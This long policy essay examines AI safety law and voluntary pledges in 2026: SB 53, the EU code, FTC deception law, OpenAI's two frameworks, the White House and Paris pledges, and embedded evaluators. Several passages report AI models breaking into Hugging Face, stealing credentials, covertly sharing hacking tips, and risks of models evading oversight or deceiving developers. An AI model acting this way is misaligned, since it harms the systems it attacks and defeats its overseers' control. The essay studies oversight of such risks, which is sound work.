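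SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has a large gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and copied private code. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, called the omission a mistake. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, where this materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that secretly share hacking tips might qualify, but the state would have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

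In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, while Anthropic had supported it. The legislature does not appear to have acted on OpenAI's request so far.

SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) set out the choices California still faced in applying it, including how detailed a framework must be. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The main threat to all three is Congress, because SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, two members of Congress had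 a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act in June, the same week that OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into a national one in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). A federal law could extend California's approach to the whole country or replace it with something weaker.

### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks whether or not they sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is a recognised way to show compliance, and a company that refuses must persuade the European Commission by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, along with some smaller companies. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security because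 it objected to other parts, particularly those on copyright. Mistral signed even though it had published no framework under the Seoul commitments.

The Commission can also fine these developers far more than California can, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, 3% is $1.95 billion, almost exactly the cost of the safety work in the earlier example and nearly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A European signatory can't reduce its legal duty by promising less, since the duty comes from the Act.

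### Broken promises as deception

Some broken pledges were already punishable in the US under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

The FTC has used this power mostly on privacy policies, which companies also write themselves. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The large penalty came only after the order was in place because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

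Safety pledges don't fit easily into consumer deception law. A customer who buys an AI system to write code may never have heard of the seller's thresholds for biological weapons, so the company would argue that they didn't affect the purchase. A promise also isn't deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind. In 2004 the FTC did act against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for applying a weakened privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. But a company that drops a promise to pause AI development has no comparable customer data to misuse.

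In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These requests could lead investigators to the companies' safety pledges, particularly any that described safeguards a company didn't have. The requests are not accusations, and the FTC has not publicly named a pledge it thinks either company broke.

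### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public claim that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required, and Fortune reported the accusation on 10 February.

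The argument was about OpenAI's rule that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning its own misbehaviour, before large-scale internal use. The table that lists the rule also describes the risk, which is that models could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

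OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project argued that the requirement applied to any model rated High.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the column of requirements contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape control. But SB 53 makes it easy for a company to rewrite a rule that is broader than it intended and publish its reasons, and OpenAI instead released the model under the old text. The law excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. Good faith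 might still reduce the penalty.

No court has decided the question, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The subpoena he served on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) is part of his investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he filed a lawsuit over the same attack in November. He said in August that his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Not For Private Gain listed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute among its reasons to doubt that OpenAI follows its framework consistently.

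### The second document

In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious text to hold OpenAI to. On 28 May 2026, the company published another one, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU code. The two OpenAI documents differ on several points:

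| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Halt work on a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No explicit halt; OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third parties" if it judges that a release needs deeper tests and such tests are available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
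| Internal models | Covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally | Covers mainly released models, and internal ones "in some cases" |
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Adds manipulation, wider loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons |
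| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions | No such clause |

Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the earlier Preparedness Framework, which is a fair description of its rules on halting development. Both documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development at that level. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable. A strict reader could infer that development must otherwise stop, but OpenAI did not write that. So when OpenAI found in August that Astra might be Critical, it had no clear duty under its legal framework to pause any training.

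The difference on outside testing is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework depends on its own view of what is needed and feasible. OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, that it was bringing in METR and three other organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Neither document required this, so neither would clearly stop OpenAI from ending it.

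The gap on internal models matters most after the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased OpenAI models. SB 53 requires every framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from models that get around oversight. OpenAI addresses this in part of one sentence on scope, a description of loss-of-control tiers that it calls partly exploratory, and a few general passages. The attorney general could argue that this is too little detail, but no one has tested how much the law requires.

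The newer document also omits the rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Its second cybersecurity tier closely matches the old High threshold but does not specifically require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project could therefore not make the same complaint about a similar release today, at least under the duty of developers to follow their own frameworks. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the omission, but it shows that a developer can remove an enforceable duty by rewriting its framework.

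The newer document is stronger in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal obligations. It calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary and says it deals with SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and says it wants to keep the policy focused on them. The policy would become unwieldy if it also had to cover every accident that might kill more than 50 people. As a result, though,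 Anthropic's best-known safety promises are in a document it does not treat as its framework under SB 53.

### Does the law make companies promise less?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to leave ambitious promises out of their legally binding text. Suppose a company is considering a promise to halt development, and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will sue over it, at a cost of $20 million in penalties, legal fees and distraction. Including the promise then has an expected cost of $2 million. The company loses nothing by leaving it out if it can publish the same words in a voluntary document and get the same credit from customers and staff. The penalty can therefore be large enough to make the company's lawyers remove the promise from the legal text, even if it is far too small to make the company keep a promise that would be worth billions to break.

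OpenAI's two documents fit this explanation closely, since the most demanding promise appears only in the voluntary one. But the law has not clearly made either company promise less overall. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework in place after May and paused some work under it in August, although its legal framework did not clearly require the pause. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it blamed rivals, and it had begun to loosen the promise in 2024, before the legislature passed the law. Google DeepMind also added its exception for careless rivals before the law passed, in February 2025.

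The voluntary documents also have some legal weight. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If OpenAI claimed to have a safeguard against a catastrophic risk that it didn't have, the rule would apply whichever document contained the claim. The rule is less useful against a sincere promise that the company later breaks, which is the usual case with pledges about pausing. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general add other duties, but not a duty to follow the Preparedness Framework.

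On this evidence, SB 53 is good at making companies report on time and keep a public record of their rules, but it does little to make them accept costly limits. The law was meant to be modest. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the state verifies their claims. To hold companies to promises such as a halt, a legislature would have to require every framework to include such promises, much as the EU sets the underlying duty itself. If it only raised the penalty, companies would have more reason to keep their frameworks short.

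From 1 January 2027, the state must publish yearly anonymised reports on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general, so the public may learn that a company failed to follow its own framework without learning which one.

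## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the pledges that followed

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety rules it publishes, but lets the company decide how demanding those rules are. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers said the industry should accept a very demanding rule and develop its models more slowly. Six companies signed a pledge at the White House later that month, and ten signed another in Paris in November, but neither pledge limits how fast companies may develop their models.

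### Nine hours on a Saturday

The statements came on 12 September, soon after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The July attack on Hugging Face had already put the industry under pressure. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a slower race. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

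Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events in US Eastern time:

- 10 a.m.: Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months.
- 11 a.m.: Musk, who runs xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI), quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.
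- 12:30 p.m.: Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 p.m.: Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed working through.

### What the four offered

Amodei made one promise that didn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could watch its safety practices from inside. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement but made no pledges.

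Amodei attached conditions to the slowdown. He wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from the governments of the US and other democracies. He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed more, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

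If the American companies were six months ahead and cut their pace by half while Chinese developers carried on as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after a year. If they cut their pace by only a tenth, it would last five years. This fits Amodei's claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The calculation may overstate how fast the lead would shrink, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models and would probably slow down too. But nobody can measure the lead exactly, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can always say that its lead is too short.

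Amodei also ranked possible deals between democracies and authoritarian governments by feasibility. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

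Altman was less inclined to wait for governments. He welcomed a federal framework, but said OpenAI could address safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce, which might cover a joint slowdown, but it doesn't stop one company from being careful on its own.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same point by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written in its own favour. Berkowitz also suspected a political motive, since showing restraint publicly might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The motive matters less than it seems, because a company that slows down for selfish reasons has still slowed down. Sacks's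 test was fair, and the companies' conduct since then gives a partial result.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Brockman represented OpenAI. Their six companies signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some people call it the accord on "Super Intelligence", after the new name for AI that Trump announced at the event.

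Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. Combined with Duball's account, they are roughly as follows:

1. Internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and gives its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking or entering systems that they shouldn't.
2. Internal audits of how well the company is doing this.
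3. Outside audits or evaluations by independent organisations.
4. An independent committee of the board, which reviews internal progress reports on the controls.

The first point relates directly to what had just gone wrong at OpenAI. Duball cites a same-day New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had called for faster testing. A security team with real power might have prevented this, but under the Joint Commitment each company decides how much power is enough.

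The audit provision is the most important one, but its wording is loose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules, while an evaluator might test only what a model can do. A company could therefore hire a firm to test one model, give the firm no access to internal decisions, and still claim to have kept the pledge.

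The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors makes a lapse much easier to notice. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the earlier promises to halt had a similar deadline. But a company could meet this one by signing a contract with an auditor, before the audit has produced any findings.

### What "morally binding" meant

The White House announced no way of enforcing the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. In practice, the only penalty for a company that broke the pledge seems to have been damage to its reputation. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone from outside to get into such complex models, although the pledge relies on outside auditors.

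Trump promised that the government would catch people who used AI for harm, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He was talking about misuse, not companies neglecting their audits. Duball notes that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken promise as deception.

Open Magazine reports that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. That would greatly change its value, but Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the agreement's four points calls for pacing the frontier, although seventeen days earlier the leaders of three of the six companies had agreed that it needed pacing and Hassabis had endorsed the idea for Google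 DeepMind.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a good argument for this view when he said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report on AI. If so, a detailed law might become outdated just as quickly, while companies can revise an audit standard in weeks. Zuckerberg asked people to see the pledge as "a start".

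Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. An auditor who can only report skipped safety work doesn't change what a company earns by skipping it. Pascal's argument is stronger for costly measures such as a halt, but Londono's is reasonable for cheaper ones, which companies may adopt once there is a common way to do them.

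### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted about 50 participants, most of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

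In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Their first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards that keep up with the models. Macron summarised the other two as better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for the companies that develop models. According to Stanciuc, the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", outside testing.

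Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not sign, so only two of the six companies in the White House pledge signed both. The United States and China did not sign either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. It is unclear why Google stayed out, since it had signed the EU's more demanding code of practice. Meta's absence is less surprising because it had refused to sign that code.

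Their absence matters because the call is for a common way of evaluating models, which is most useful if it covers all the leading ones. This one leaves out Gemini and all of Meta's models. Several companies that did sign have never built a frontier general-purpose model. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the call is too weak. Stanciuc found no common risk limits or deadlines in it. The criticism is fair, since a company can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate. But LawZero, the safety organisation founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, supports the call, and Bengio has a reputation for being hard to satisfy on AI safety. Sharing alerts could be useful even without penalties, because one company's accident often points to a weakness in other companies' systems, and sending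 a warning takes little effort.

Set beside the list from 2023, the two newer pledges look like this:

| | White House, 2023 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, including Amazon and Microsoft | 6: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 10, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Tests | Before release, by staff and outside experts | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment | A common framework for evaluation |
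| Outside check | Outside experts help to test new models | Independent auditors or evaluators | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Duties inside the company | Limits on who can reach model weights | Internal audits and an independent board committee | Shutdown mechanisms |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Not among the four points | Alerts about serious incidents |
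| Public reports on models | Yes | Not among the four points | Transparency named as a priority |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 for hiring auditors | None |
| Limit on risk or speed | None | None | None |

The Joint Commitment is narrower than the 2023 list, with nothing on watermarks, rewards for finding faults or research on harms to society. But it goes deeper on whether anyone can check what a company does internally. The 2023 commitments required no such check.

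### Assessors at Anthropic

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A dangerous model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, and tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

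Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information.

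METR began studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic before anyone signed a pledge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and looking at performance data, staffing and the computing power used for training. The pledge did not prompt this study, but it may help similar ones continue.

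METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing, so readers at least know how large the gap is.

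### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. It signed up four organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out most of their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
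| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far; later, a test of its monitoring | OpenAI chooses the run; METR sets priorities within it |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

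These are credible organisations with good questions, and no law required OpenAI to invite them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

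Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

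The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious of these limits, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. If Transluce found a similar danger in December, it would report it to the committee but could not publish it.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo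 can establish it independently.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for assessments of this kind and that it expected to deepen them over time. An assessor can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Some of these rules are reasonable, since Slack contains private conversations and trade secrets unrelated to safety. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details.

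Altman set no date, so the pledge is unfulfilled rather than broken. More worryingly, Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its White House commitments and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. The programme is probably sufficient under the Joint Commitment but falls well short of what Altman said. If OpenAI never goes further, the weaker joint pledge will have given it a respectable way to drop the stronger promise it made alone.

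By early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had shown no public sign of comparable programmes, though they still had until the end of the month.

### Whether anything slowed

The clearest slowdown since September is Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's pauses in August came before the calls, so the calls can't have caused them. Google, Meta and xAI have not publicly announced a comparable delay.

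Other signs point to faster development. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, so training there has grown, or at least has not shrunk, since OpenAI let its biggest planned run go ahead on 28 August. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that, in METR's latest tests of public models, the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The measurement difficulty is a problem for any future limit on the pace of development, because someone would have to measure that pace.

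In a study at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to progress on messier work. The data end in October, too early to show any effect of the September pledge.

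The cause METR proposed matters more for a slowdown than the exact figure. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the trend over the next year. A company whose models help with its research speeds up without deciding to. To stay at the same speed, it would have to use those models less in research, or train fewer new ones, while its rivals kept getting help from theirs. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful model for development is a small step in that direction.

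By Sacks's test, Anthropic has done something to pace itself without waiting for the government, though it took eleven weeks to act and the delay is short. OpenAI has postponed its share sale and let in assessors on limited terms, but it hasn't announced a new slowdown of its own since Sacks issued the challenge.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman published their essay calling for joint limits on the same day Anthropic announced its delay. In the essay, as quoted by Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they pass each new capability threshold.

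*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future by building it, and that they think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

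The proposal goes further than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework in one respect. Under the framework, the company can always continue if its safeguards are good enough. Under the proposal, the gap between machines and people is a danger in itself, so even a well-behaved model could be too far ahead. But OpenAI did not propose a number for the gap, name anyone to measure it, or commit to observing a limit unilaterally. Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", which is harsh on a text that OpenAI offered as a starting point for discussion, but fair as a description of what would bind OpenAI today.

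Downes also mentions perplexity, the measure the essay refers to, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Mowshowitz called it an "excellent sign" that OpenAI had published its models' perplexity over time. But a company could stay within a cap on perplexity and still build something dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

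Anthropic puts more weight on law than OpenAI does. In his September essay, Amodei asked for voluntary steps, regulation, and government help with coordination between companies. Altman also welcomed federal rules, but the two companies differ on who should act first if Congress does nothing. Congress has not acted so far. OpenAI's approach could produce a limit sooner, while Anthropic's would make the limit much harder to abandon and would also deal with the antitrust problem.

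### Whether it helps to promise together

Signing a joint pledge doesn't change the numbers in the earlier two-company table, where each company gains by skipping the safety work. Both can be expected to keep the pledge only if each can find out what the other is doing and no third company outside the agreement is taking customers from them.

The pledges of 2026 are weak on the second condition. The Joint Commitment includes the leading American developers but no Chinese ones, and the Paris Call has neither Google nor Meta. A careful company therefore can't be sure that competitors who haven't signed will also hold back, and Amodei concedes this when he says there is a limit to how far democracies can slow down.

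Signing together does seem to help with measures that carry little commercial risk. When every leading American developer accepts outside assessors, none loses customers by it, and a deadline makes a company without an assessor stand out. Companies have taken the riskier measures alone. OpenAI paused training in August, before either pledge existed. Anthropic offered evaluators access before any other company had agreed to, and delayed a model when no joint pledge required it. Anthropic may have found this easier because rivals had publicly agreed on 12 September that slowing down was sensible, but the later pledges did not provide that support.

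METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to work inside OpenAI, so the same organisation can examine two rivals that don't trust each other's accounts of themselves. This may be the most useful part of the new arrangements, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Competition still limits what METR can publish, since Anthropic removed evidence from its report to keep it from other developers, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. If the two companies agreed on a limit, METR could perhaps tell each of them whether the other was keeping to it without revealing how either one trains its models. Neither the Joint Commitment nor OpenAI's terms for its assessors appears to give METR that job.

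## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries

The AI pledges of late 2026 are too recent to judge, but two older industries have had voluntary safety programmes for decades. US chemical companies set up Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster in India, and US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Studies comparing chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care have mostly found disappointing results. INPO has a much better reputation, although the evidence for that reputation is harder to check and its members had less to lose by being careful.

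### Promises after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak soon afterwards. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except near the plants, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation.

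The chemical industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Nash explains that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme.

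Every member of the US association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to transport. The codes specified what companies should set up, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company chose its own targets, much as AI developers later chose their own thresholds.

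Companies also graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other.

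### What 3,606 plants released

Outsiders can evaluate Responsible Care better than most voluntary programmes because a federal law made US plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year from 1987. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996, which covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

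Adding up the pounds would have made large plants look bad and treated mild chemicals like deadly ones. King and Lenox therefore gave each plant a score for each year:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that a plant must report. The limit is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
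2. For each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release that year. The formula was *E\** = *a* + *bs* + *cs*², where *s* is the plant's size and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to that branch and year.
3. They subtracted this expected figure from the plant's actual releases and scaled the difference by how widely plants in the branch varied.

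If a plant is expected to release 100 units but releases 130, and plants in its branch typically differ from their expected releases by 20 units, its score is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5, so it is dirtier than its peers. If it scores 1.0 the next year, it has improved by 0.5. Because the expected figure changes every year, a plant that cleans up only as fast as its branch keeps the same score.

The companies that joined the programme were larger and better known than the others, and polluted more for their size and sector. Although the dirtiest companies have the most to learn, King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, but this test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had probably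 not helped, and were cautious about saying that it had done harm.

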